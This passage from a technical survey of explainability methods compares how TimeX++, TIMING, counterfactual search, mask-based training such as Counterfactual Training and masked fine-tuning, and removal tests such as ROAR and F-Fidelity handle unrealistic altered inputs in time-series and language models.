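With Zheng and colleagues' default of r = 0.5, this term holds each reading at an even chance of being kept or hidden unless the other terms move it. This is the opposite of the sparse and decisive mask they say it enforces. The penalty is zero for a reading with π = 0.5 and 0.69 for one that the mask definitely keeps or definitely hides. Only a smaller r favours small masks. At r = 0.1, which the label-flipping version uses, the penalty is 2.30 for definitely keeping a reading and 0.11 for definitely hiding it.

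TimeX++ found the right readings more often than earlier methods on most tests. Its AUPRC on FreqShapes, a simulated dataset, was 0.891, compared with 0.832 for TimeX, 0.752 for integrated gradients and 0.220 for Dynamask. On heart recordings, it scored 0.660 and TimeX scored 0.472. The reference answers for these recordings mark the part of each heartbeat where arrhythmias show up. A good classifier should use that part, but the one being explained may not have.

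### Can the generator write the label?

The original classifier stays fixed during training, so TimeX++ cannot develop a code the way TimeX can. But its generator can still produce patterns that the classifier already recognises. The generator receives the whole original series, including the hidden readings, and its training rewards outputs that preserve the classifier's original prediction. If the mask hides an abnormal heartbeat, the generator can generate another one. The classifier then returns the same prediction, and the hidden beat seems unnecessary.

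L_KL does not prevent this, because real recordings contain abnormal beats too. The main restraint is L_bound, which pulls hidden readings toward random noise. But L_bound averages over the whole series, so moving ten of 360 readings by one unit adds only 10/360 ≈ 0.028 to L_bound.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the risk is real. When they removed L_bound, AUPRC fell from 0.891 to 0.194 on FreqShapes and from 0.660 to 0.152 on the heart recordings. This is most likely because the generator could rewrite the hidden readings freely, so the mask no longer had to keep the important readings. With L_bound in place, the high scores on simulated data show that leakage did not dominate, since training would otherwise have done little to make the mask select the right readings.

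Real data usually have no ground truth for which inputs matter, so leakage is harder to detect. One could check for it by giving the generator a mask that hides everything. If the classifier still returns the original prediction for most series, the generator must be supplying the label.

### How close is realistic?

Zheng and colleagues measure realism in three ways. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability around every real series, adds up the bumps, and reports the logarithm of the total at each altered series. KL divergence compares the distribution of altered series with that of real ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two groups through a similarity function k:

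MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(altered, altered) − 2 × average k(real, altered)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if altered series resemble real ones as much as the members of each group resemble one another. The table shows results for two simulated datasets. A higher log density and a lower KL or MMD indicate a closer match.

| What fills the hidden readings | FreqShapes: density | KL | MMD | SeqComb-UV: density | KL | MMD |
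|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −36.7 | 0.144 | 0.077 | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Averages | −36.5 | 0.147 | 0.078 | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random noise | −53.9 | 0.289 | 0.024 | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++ generator | −28.8 | 0.096 | 0.016 | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

TimeX++ has the best figure in every column except the last. On SeqComb-UV, random noise has by far the best MMD but the worst density and KL divergence. Its MMD is probably good because the noise matches the mean and spread of the data at each step, and MMD is largely insensitive to its lack of continuity over time.

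None of these figures shows that a particular altered series is plausible. KL and MMD describe a whole collection of series, so they can stay low even if ten in a thousand contain a stopped heart. One patient's explanation may depend on one of those ten. A generator that ignored its input and returned other patients' records would also score perfectly on both measures.

Kernel density does score each series separately, but a series with high density is not necessarily typical. For 200 independent, normally distributed readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the series with the highest density is a flat line at zero. Its log density is about 100 higher than that of a typical real series, yet no real series would be flat. A generator could therefore raise its density score by smoothing out the noise, even though this makes the series less realistic. The published comparison has no row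 for real series, so it is hard to know whether −57.9 is a good value.

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) uses three outlier detectors to judge plausibility. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a series from the rest, the local outlier factor compares the density of data around a series with the density around its neighbours, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data. Outlier detectors suit the purpose better because they can flag a single bad series, including a flat line far from all real ones. They can still miss an impossible detail in an otherwise ordinary record.

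Making the generated series more realistic also improved the explanations only slightly. Without L_KL, the term that encourages realism, TimeX++'s AUPRC fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on FreqShapes, from 0.660 to 0.642 on the heart recordings, and from 0.759 to 0.748 on a third dataset. These drops are much smaller than the one caused by removing L_bound. The reference in L_bound is partly random noise, so the term that matters most for accuracy pulls the generated series away from realism.

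### Keeping segments intact

TIMING applies a similar idea to integrated gradients, which has no mask to learn. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole series toward a baseline, usually zero, and measures at each stage how sensitive the output is to each reading. The score is the reading times its average sensitivity:

score = x_t × average of ∂f/∂x_t over the series α·x, for α from 0 to 1

Most of the series along this path are unrealistic. Halfway to zero, the heart rates 96, 104, 112, 120 and 128 become 48, 52, 56, 60 and 64, and at a tenth of their size they are about 10 to 13. Rescaling the data so that zero is the average helps only partly, because halfway along the path every variable then fluctuates half as much as normal. Jang and colleagues also point out that shrinking everything together preserves the relationships between readings, so the method never tests what happens when those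 relationships break.

TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their original values and shrinks only the rest. If M is 1 for readings that shrink and 0 for readings that stay, the model receives

α·M·x + (1 − M)·x

TIMING scores a reading by multiplying its value by the output's average sensitivity to it, taken over the random choices in which the reading shrinks. It draws new segments at each stage of a single path, so it needs about as many runs as ordinary integrated gradients. Unlike scores from ordinary integrated gradients, TIMING's scores need not sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

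Suppose TIMING keeps the last two heart rates. The halfway series becomes 48, 52, 56, 120, 128. Its distance from the original, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, falls from 126 to 90. But the heart rate now more than doubles in one hour, whereas the series rose smoothly when all five readings were shrunk. A series closer to the original is therefore not always more plausible. Keeping whole segments is still better than keeping scattered readings, because it creates fewer of these jumps.

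Jang and colleagues compared the versions with a new metric that removes readings one by one and adds up the changes in output. On intensive-care records, with removed readings replaced by zeros, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342. Keeping random single readings raised the score to at most 0.354, and keeping segments raised it to 0.366. The standard errors were about 0.02, so this is weak evidence for keeping segments. The gain was much larger on a dataset of boiler faults, from 0.752 to 1.578. By the same metric, even ordinary integrated gradients scored higher than Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on most real datasets.

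### Searching for a change that flips the prediction

The mask methods above mostly look for what preserves a prediction, whereas label-flipping counterfactuals change the input to reverse it. For example, a counterfactual might show how a heart recording would have to differ for the classifier to call it normal. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys methods for finding such changes in time series and compares them on whether the prediction flips, how small the change is, how few readings it touches, and how plausible the result is.

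These aims conflict, and a search that considers only the first two tends to find adversarial noise. Suppose a classifier adds up 200 readings, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. Moving every reading by 0.1 standard deviations against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 0.01 per reading, or 2 overall, and the probability falls to 0.27. This flips the prediction, although nobody would notice the change on a chart. The changes follow the classifier's weights and don't reflect any difference between healthy and sick hearts.

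The simplest way to make replacement values more realistic is to copy them from real data. Native Guide finds the most similar training series that the classifier assigns to another class and copies stretches of it into the original. CoMTE copies whole variables from a series in the target class. The copied values are real, but they may not fit the neighboring values or the other variables. If a dataset has only one variable, CoMTE replaces the entire series. The result is then a real series, but it shows the reader only what one member of the target class looks like.

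Other methods search more freely but favor results that resemble real data. Glacier uses gradients to adjust the readings or a compressed representation of them, and limits which parts may change. In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026) also use a gradient search, but penalize distance from the nearest real series in the target class. They measure distance with a form of dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress time to align two series, so a heartbeat that comes slightly late still counts as similar. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) train a generator on radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters. They report 18.7% better plausibility than earlier methods and the highest interpretability scores in a human study.

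A realistic series can still require a change that is impossible for the person recorded. Yan and Wang (2023), in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*, consider a model that infers sleep stages from breathing. Older people breathe less regularly and spend more of the night awake, so the easiest way to change the prediction from "awake" to "deep sleep" may be to make a 60-year-old breathe like a 50-year-old. Their model infers background facts such as age from the recording and holds them fixed while it searches for a new breathing pattern. It is built to explain its own predictions, so it does not explain an existing classifier.

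### Limiting where the change can occur

The label-flipping mode of TimeX++ restricts the location of the change. A mask selects a small part of the series, and a generator proposes an edit E that applies only there:

new series = original + M·E

The edit can only change values inside the mask, so it cannot spread tiny changes over the whole series as in the 200-reading example. During training, the method also adds some variation from a random series in the target class, and L_bound penalizes any of that variation outside the mask.

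The table shows results for heart recordings. Its last column divides the average change over all readings by the share of readings changed. CONFETTI is another method that searches for a short stretch to change.

| Method | Predictions flipped | Average confidence in target class | Share of readings changed | Average change per changed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 0.94 | 100% | 0.28 |
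| CONFETTI | 98% | 0.51 | 29% | 0.28 |
| TimeX++ | 85% | 0.85 | 8% | 3.0 |

TimeX++ changes few readings, but it changes each one about eleven times as much as the other two methods do. It limits where edits can occur but has much less control over their size. Zheng and colleagues say the confined edits are guaranteed to be meaningful, but a few huge jumps in a heartbeat could be as unrealistic as noise spread thinly over the recording. Their density, KL and MMD figures do not settle this because they cover only the importance-scoring mode.

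Adding random noise helps detect adversarial edits, because a flip that depends on a precise pattern of tiny changes should disappear when noise disturbs the pattern. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) applies this test to Native Guide, CoMTE and two other methods, at noise levels up to 1.2 times the typical spread of the data. When Zheng and colleagues added noise at half of the time steps in two simulated datasets, more than 80% of TimeX++'s flips survived, and CoMTE did about as well. Passing the test suggests that an edit is not adversarial noise, but a large unrealistic spike would also pass.

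### Editing concepts instead of readings

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) removes learned concepts instead of choosing individual readings to hide. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each series with a small number of active features, called concepts, and rebuilds the series from them. To test a concept, the method switches it off, rebuilds the series and runs the model being explained on the result. One concept can affect many readings, so switching it off can change the series in several places at once.

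TimeSAE's loss trains it to reconstruct the series accurately, use few active concepts and keep the prediction unchanged. Another term trains the encoder to recover new combinations of concepts from the series the decoder builds from them, and a further term trains the network on changes that flip the label. On electricity data, TimeSAE's reconstructed series were slightly closer to real ones than those of TimeX++ (log density −43.6 against −44.1, MMD 0.016 against 0.018), but both differences are within the reported margins of error.

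Oublal and colleagues report that TimeSAE finds important readings better than every earlier method, but its AUPRC on FreqShapes is 0.741 in their breakdown of the loss, while TimeX++ has 0.891 in its own papers, so the ranking may depend on the setup. TimeSAE also has the leakage problem, because its training rewards the decoder for preserving the prediction. The decoder can learn to add whatever the classifier responds to, in which case switching off a concept partly measures what the decoder added.

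## Training the model to handle missing parts

Generators and learned masks are meant to make altered inputs resemble real ones. The opposite approach keeps a crude replacement rule, such as a mask token, and trains the model on inputs altered that way. A masked sentence is OOD only for a model trained without masks, so a model trained on thousands of masked sentences can process another as an ordinary input.

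### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. For every sentence in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and hides the rest. They give the copy the same label and train the model on both. Hiding the tokens that an explanation method would hide might match later use more closely, but a single explanation can take thousands of runs of the model, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

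The training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets but made the models much better at handling missing tokens. When Hase and colleagues repeated their comparison of replacement rules with BERT on SNLI, the trained models' accuracy on altered inputs improved by up to 22.9 points. The choice of rule also made little difference after training. The one significant difference they report was 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero embeddings with 80% of tokens hidden. Zero embeddings had done badly on ordinary models, so the lack of training with them caused much of the harm.

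The training copies do not cover every input that explanations use. They keep at most half the tokens, whereas leave-one-out keeps all but one. A model trained on both complete and half-masked sentences can probably handle a single mask, but its training included no such examples. Shapley values also require the model's output with every token masked, and the copies do not include that case either.

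### Why the explanation scores fell

Hase and colleagues scored explanations with two measures, which the table gives in percentage points. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence when it is given only the words an explanation selected, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those words are hidden, so higher is better. Random search tries up to about 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the measure.

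| Method | Sufficiency on SNLI: ordinary model | After Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness on BoolQ: ordinary model | After Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |

With random search, comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points. Sufficiency got worse by 16.92 points on SNLI and changed little elsewhere. Hase and colleagues consider it a mistake to prefer the ordinary models for seeming easier to explain. An ordinary model's confidence can jump toward 0 or 1 on an unfamiliar fragment, and a search only has to find one with that effect. On this view, the ordinary models' scores were inflated because they partly measured how easily the search could find inputs that the model handles strangely.

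Another possible explanation is that training with missing words teaches a model to spread its reliance over more of the sentence. Hiding the top words would then really matter less, so comprehensiveness would fall even if the earlier model's score had been accurate. The BoolQ results fit either explanation.

The SNLI results fit the inflation explanation better. A model that has learned to use redundant evidence should do better on fragments, but sufficiency got worse after the training. The ordinary model was slightly more confident when given a few selected words than when given the complete input, much like the question-answering model that became more confident when its question was reduced to "did". Integrated gradients, which does not search through fragments, improved on SNLI after the training.

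### Predicting the next word from part of the context

A model that predicts the next word needs a separate explanation for every word. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict the same next word. They call this set a rationale. Checking every set would take far too long, so their method, greedy rationalization, builds one up:

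1. Start with the latest word.
2. Try adding each remaining word, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the predicted word.
3. Repeat until the predicted word is the model's top choice.

In the paper's illustration, the predicted word is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives 0.13 and adding "and" gives 0.03, so the method chooses "loud".

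These comparisons are meaningful only if the model's predictions from partial contexts are compatible, meaning that they could all come from one probability distribution. With the second of three words hidden, the prediction for the third must satisfy

p(y_3 | y_1) = Σ over k of p(y_3 | y_1, y_2 = k) × p(y_2 = k | y_1)

Suppose that after "loud", a model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.3 and "music" a probability of 0.7. It gives "bark" a probability of 0.5 after "loud dogs" and 0 after "loud music". To be consistent, it must give "bark" a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 when the second word is hidden. Ordinary training uses only complete contexts, so it doesn't prevent the model from returning 0.60 instead.

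Computing the sum directly is impractical when many words are missing. Vafa and colleagues instead use word dropout, which hides random earlier words during training while the model learns to predict the next one. The best possible predictions in this task are the true probabilities given the visible words, which are always compatible.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a context of 1,024 tokens. If every subset of those tokens were equally likely to be sampled, 99% of the samples would keep between 464 and 560 tokens, and training would include almost no short rationales. So Vafa and colleagues kept the full context half the time. The other half of the time, they first picked how many tokens to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picked which ones. Fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took 15 hours on one graphics processor.

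Before this fine-tuning, GPT-2 often made nonsensical predictions from partial contexts. When it was given only the word "the" somewhere after the first position, its top prediction was another "the". The fine-tuning corrected this without hurting predictions from complete contexts.

The fine-tuning also shortened the rationales. One test used texts containing an irrelevant sentence, such as a story in which a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a dream, and then names the capital. Greedy rationales for these texts averaged 13.1 tokens before the fine-tuning and 7.1 after, and the share that avoided the irrelevant sentence entirely rose from 30% to 43%. The longer rationales were accurate for the original model, which needed those tokens to reach its prediction, but some of the tokens probably helped only by making the fragment look more like ordinary text.

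Gradient and attention methods needed at least 14.5 tokens on the fine-tuned model. That comparison favours the greedy method, since it is the only one designed to find short rationales. Its rationales also agreed best with the words people had chosen in 107 story passages, except when each method could pick only five tokens, where average attention weights agreed better.

A model trained perfectly with word dropout returns the average prediction over likely values of the missing words. Conditional replacement computes the same average, but with a separate generator and many more runs. Both methods therefore share the weakness that predictable words, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", score close to zero.

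### Masked fine-tuning

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) train classifiers to handle any amount of masking. They leave half of each batch unmasked and mask each text in the other half at its own rate, drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. They use RoBERTa, which was pretrained with only a small share of tokens masked and can lose its ability to handle masks during ordinary fine-tuning.

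Masked fine-tuning did not reduce ordinary performance on any of 16 datasets. Half of each batch had to stay unmasked, because training only on masked text did reduce ordinary performance. When the researchers masked all of the text, the models with masked fine-tuning did as well as always guessing the most common class, which is about the best possible with no text to read. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so the masks were skewing their predictions.

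The random masks used in training may still differ from an explanation's masks, which hide particular words. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then tested whether texts masked according to an explanation produced unusual activations. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing means that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. The test also flagged completely masked texts on a few datasets where accuracy looked normal, probably because its reference data contained very few such texts.

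Masked fine-tuning needs roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic tasks. Madsen and colleagues found leave-one-out more faithful than gradient methods on their models. They could not show that masked fine-tuning had made leave-one-out more faithful, because their test is valid only for models that can handle masks.

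These experiments all used text, and patient records would raise a further problem. Doctors order laboratory tests when they suspect something, so a missing result can itself be evidence about the patient. A random mask carries no such information. A monitor would therefore need one marker for tests nobody ordered and another for results the analyst hid, because it could not learn the right response to both from a single marker.

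### Language models that learn from masks

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that a model be trained on the altered inputs, a requirement called validity. Methods that mask words in language models, such as the one in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), meet this requirement only if the models have learned what the mask means. For models that predict the next token, Madsen and colleagues suggest adding random masks to the training text, or telling a chat model in the prompt that some content may be redacted.

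Masked-diffusion language models meet the condition much more naturally. Training masks a random share of a text's tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to predict them. To generate text, the model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over many steps. It therefore learns to treat a mask as the absence of information at that position.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds Steerling-8B this way and scores prompt tokens with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. It describes every state on the path from mask to word as one the model was trained on. That seems too strong, because training shows the model either a mask or a word at each position, never a blend. Replacing words with masks, without the intermediate steps, avoids the problem.

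Later training can also undo the benefit. When developers turned LLaDA, another masked-diffusion model, into a chat model, they masked only the answers. Steerling-8B's developers masked the user's messages as well, so that the model could still handle prompts with missing parts.

Even then, random masking makes some patterns extremely rare. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, score how much each prompt token supports the answer at every layer and every step of writing. Their baseline masks the whole prompt but keeps the text generated so far. Suppose the prompt and the answer have 20 tokens each, and training masks all 40 at one rate drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The chance of masking exactly the prompt is

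∫ t²⁰ (1 − t)²⁰ dt = 20!·20!/41!

or about 1 in 5.7 trillion. If the prompt and the answer each get their own rate, the chance is 1/21², or 1 in 441. Steerling-8B's training recipe draws a separate rate for each block of text, but its instruction tuning uses one rate for a whole conversation. A model may generalise well to patterns it has never seen, but this has to be tested.

Using trained masks, Aswal and Hudelot found that on puzzles that require following a chain of facts, support for the correct answer was concentrated on the facts in the chain, particularly in later layers and early in generation. Even with trained masks, an analyst must still choose what to explain. If a diffusion model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the analyst can ask which prompt words explain the final answer or which explain a half-finished stage. Nguyen argues that these are different questions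 and that no single test can evaluate the answers to all of them.

It is unclear how much this approach reduces a model's capability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used two to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling-8B has other features meant to make it interpretable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking. Heavy masking during initial training did reduce the model's factual knowledge, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports recovering most of it in a later stage.

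### Which model the explanation describes

The main objection to this remedy is that it explains a different model from the original. Hase and colleagues made this objection themselves in their reply to Hooker and colleagues, and it applies to Counterfactual Training.

The objection is much weaker if developers deploy the retrained model, because the model they explain is then the one people use. Madsen and colleagues insist on this for that reason. However, the developers accept any loss of accuracy and have to plan for explanations before training.

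The scores can still be misread. For example, when the two sensors that always agree both read 2, a monitor may use only the second. Training with masks teaches the monitor to return 2 when either reading is visible, so each sensor gets a Shapley value of 1. These values correctly reflect that the monitor would use the first sensor if the second reading were marked as missing, but it may still ignore the first sensor on complete records.

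The objection is much stronger when the retrained model is used only to explain a different model. Suppose a hospital keeps its original monitor, and an auditor trains a second one to explain it. The two may agree on every complete record but respond differently when readings are missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature scores with opposite signs. Hase and colleagues raise the same concern about EVAL-X, which trains a separate model to evaluate explanations.

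Training the stand-in on the original's outputs instead of the true labels makes the two models more alike, but the stand-in can still give a misleading explanation of the original. A perfect copy of the two-sensor monitor would still give the first sensor half the credit, although the original never uses it. Outside auditors will often need such a stand-in, because they can run a company's model but cannot retrain it.

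### Whether keeping the label teaches uncertainty

Training on altered inputs helps only if it teaches the model to respond sensibly to them. Keeping the original label seems like a poor way to do this. If "a wonderful film" becomes "a [MASK] film" and keeps its positive label, the model seems to learn that the fragment is positive.

But "a dull film" produces the same fragment with a negative label. Suppose 70% of the reviews that reduce to this fragment are positive, and the model gives it a probability q of being positive. The average training loss is

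−0.7·ln(q) − 0.3·ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The labels are certain in each case, but the best prediction is their frequency. Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label in much the same way, arguing that an ideal model would give calibrated predictions based on the evidence it can still see.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences of 17 random 0s and 1s, where the model had to predict the majority digit. Given only a single 1, the correct probability that 1s are in the majority is 0.60. Given five 1s and no 0s, it is 0.93. Two models predicted equally well from complete sequences, but only the one trained with word dropout gave suitably uncertain predictions when digits were missing.

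Real text is harder to handle because most long fragments occur only once. A network trained on a rare name beside a negative label may memorise the pair and predict that label with unwarranted confidence. Changing the masks on each pass through the data should reduce this but may not prevent it.

Madsen and colleagues' result with fully masked text is limited evidence of sensible uncertainty, because it is based on the model's answers and not its probabilities. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the more common answer is right 62% of the time. A model that gave this answer a probability of 0.99 for every blank passage would match the baseline accuracy, although its confidence should be close to 0.62.

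Good calibration on random fragments also does not guarantee good calibration on fragments selected by a search. Suppose a model's confidence is too high on some fragments and too low on others, but right on average. A search through 1,000 fragments for the highest confidence will tend to pick one where the model is overconfident. Hase and colleagues tried training on fragments from real explanations in the final pass through the data, but this took a lot of computation. The resulting models sometimes had explanation scores close to those of ordinary models, which suggests they were still less robust than models trained on random fragments.

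## Testing explanations without repeating the problem

Real models rarely come with a correct explanation to compare against. Researchers therefore usually test an explanation by removing the highest-scoring items and measuring how the output changes. This test also needs a rule for replacing the removed items, so unrealistic inputs can distort it just as they distort explanations.

### Four removal tests

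Let f(x) be the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, and let T_k be the k items with the highest scores. Four tests are common.

| Test | Formula | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without T_k) | Higher |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(T_k only) | Lower |
| Deletion | Average of f(x without T_k) over k = 1, 2, …, m | Lower |
| Insertion | Average of f(T_k only) over k = 1, 2, …, m | Higher |

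In all four, the output can change because the model lost information or because the altered input is strange. To separate the two, let g be the average output when likely values fill the gap. Then

f(x) − f(altered x) = [f(x) − g] + [g − f(altered x)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing information, and the second is the effect of the input's strangeness. In the earlier review "not a dull moment", deleting "dull" lowered the probability of a positive review from 0.92 to 0.55. If filling that position with likely words gave an average probability of 0.70, lost information would account for 0.22 of the fall and the broken sentence for 0.15. Comprehensiveness measures only the total fall of 0.37.

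Strangeness can change the ranking of methods because it doesn't add the same amount to every method's result. The amount differs because methods select different items. A method that picks scattered readings creates a much less plausible series than one that picks a single block, and it may get a better result for that reason alone.

### When the test and the method share a rule

Pham and colleagues measured how much input marginalization benefits from a deletion test that, like the method itself, uses BERT to fill gaps. One version of the test deleted the highest-scoring words, and the other replaced each with BERT's most likely guess, until 20% of the words had been removed or replaced. The table shows the averages for film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (e-SNLI), and lower values are better.

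| Source of the scores | SST-2, test deletes words | SST-2, test uses BERT | e-SNLI, test deletes words | e-SNLI, test uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
| Leave-one-out, padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Leave-one-out, unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |

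Input marginalization ranks last whenever the test deletes words and first whenever it replaces them using BERT. On SST-2, the switch from deletion to BERT moves leave-one-out with deletion from first to last. The explanations are the same in both versions of the test, so the reversal can only come from the test's replacement rule. Input marginalization also moves from last to first on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplies the replacement words.

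The first step of a deletion test shows why this happens. Leave-one-out with deletion ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the output most. The test then deletes that word and measures how far the output falls, so no other method can do better at this step. The same is true of any other rule for removing words, as long as leave-one-out and the test both use it. The advantage isn't guaranteed at later steps, where several words are missing, but the table suggests that much of it remains.

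Pham and colleagues argue that insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) propose testing attributions with realistic counterfactuals in autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time and are rarely trained on text with gaps. This should reduce the effect of unrealistic inputs. But the bias remains if the model that generates the test's counterfactuals resembles the generator inside one of the explanation methods, because that method then has an advantage.

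### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which trains a new model on inputs without the highest-scoring items, so that altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Researchers repeat this with 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the items removed, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random items. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They replaced words with mask tokens instead of deleting them, because a text's length can itself be informative. For time series, researchers can replace the removed values with zeros or averages.

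Redundancy can make a correct explanation fail this test. The monitor in the earlier example uses only the second of two sensors that always agree, so a correct explanation gives the second sensor all the credit. ROAR removes that sensor and trains a new monitor, which learns to use the first one and is just as accurate. The explanation then looks no better than a random one. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example with the text "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to identify the sentiment.

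Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks the 10% with the highest scores, trains a new model, recomputes the scores for that model, and uses them to choose the next 10% to mask. Once "great" is gone, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method should give "liked" a high score in the next round. They tested this procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information. With a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal and ordinary ROAR did not.

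Madsen and colleagues summarise the results in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU):

RACU = area between the random curve and the explanation's curve / area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked

Suppose random masking gives 90%, 80% and 50% accuracy with none, half and all of the words masked, and masking by importance gives 90%, 60% and 50%. The area between the two curves is 10, and the area between the random-masking curve and the 50% line is 25, so RACU is 10/25, or 40%. A negative value means the explanation did worse than random masking.

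Across eight datasets, no explanation method was consistently best. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −14% with a recurrent network and 57% with RoBERTa. With the recurrent network, attention weights did better than integrated gradients on SNLI (37% against −14%) but worse on film reviews (16% against 38%). A good result on one model and task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. The recursive step mattered on Diabetes, a set of medical texts averaging about 2,200 tokens, where only Recursive ROAR showed that gradient scores were faithful.

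### What retraining cannot test

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates an explanation method for a model architecture, not for one particular trained model. The recursive version is even further removed from the original model, because from the second round onward it explains models trained on masked text. A hospital therefore can't use either version to check one explanation of its own monitor.

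Retraining also introduces class leakage. If an explanation gives "bad" a high score in negative reviews, ROAR masks the word there but leaves it in positive reviews such as "not bad at all". The new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. RoBERTa's accuracy on one question-answering task rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is. This still makes comparisons between explanation methods unfair, since some may leak more than others.

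Another limitation is the amount of computation required. Nine masking levels and five random seeds require 45 trained models for each explanation method and dataset. The researchers also have to explain every training example, which rules out slow methods such as SHAP. Even Recursive ROAR can miss redundant items if it removes them in the same round, and a round that removes 10% of a 2,200-token text removes 220 tokens at once.

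Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid most of this cost by fine-tuning the model only once, on inputs with random items missing. The masks do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak the class through one. To test an explanation that marks the top s of n items, F-Fidelity removes a random selection of them:

number removed = min(α·s, β·n)

Here α is the share of the marked items to remove, and β is the largest share of the input removed during fine-tuning. For a series of 1,000 readings with 400 marked, α = 0.5 would remove 200, but β = 0.1 limits the number to 100. The score is the model's original accuracy minus its average accuracy after these removals. A companion score is based on removing items from the unmarked part.

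The score can also suggest how many items matter. While s is smaller than the number of important items, every removed item is important. Once s exceeds that number, some of the removed items are unimportant, and the score eventually starts to fall. Zheng and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which items fall into distinct tiers of importance.

To compare tests, they replaced growing shares of a good explanation with noise, so that the correct ranking was known. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. On boiler sensor data, the tests that removed unmarked readings had the following correlations with the correct ranking.

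| Test | Correlation with the correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.22 |
| ROAR | 0.36 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 0.53 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.86 |

When the tests removed the marked readings instead, all four ranked the versions almost perfectly. Ordinary removal also did as well as F-Fidelity on two text datasets, so the extra training is not always necessary. ROAR did worst on images, where it ranked one set of explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

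Detecting added noise is fairly easy, though, so it doesn't show that F-Fidelity can choose between two good methods that disagree. The limit β controls how many items are missing but not which ones. Removing 100 readings from one important stretch may still produce an unusual input for a model trained with 100 scattered gaps. F-Fidelity also evaluates a fine-tuned model, so its results apply to the original only if the two models respond similarly.

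### Effects that cancel out

Jang and colleagues found a different problem in tests that remove many readings at once. Suppose one reading raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither appears to matter. An explanation that picked two weaker readings with effects in the same direction would score better on the test.

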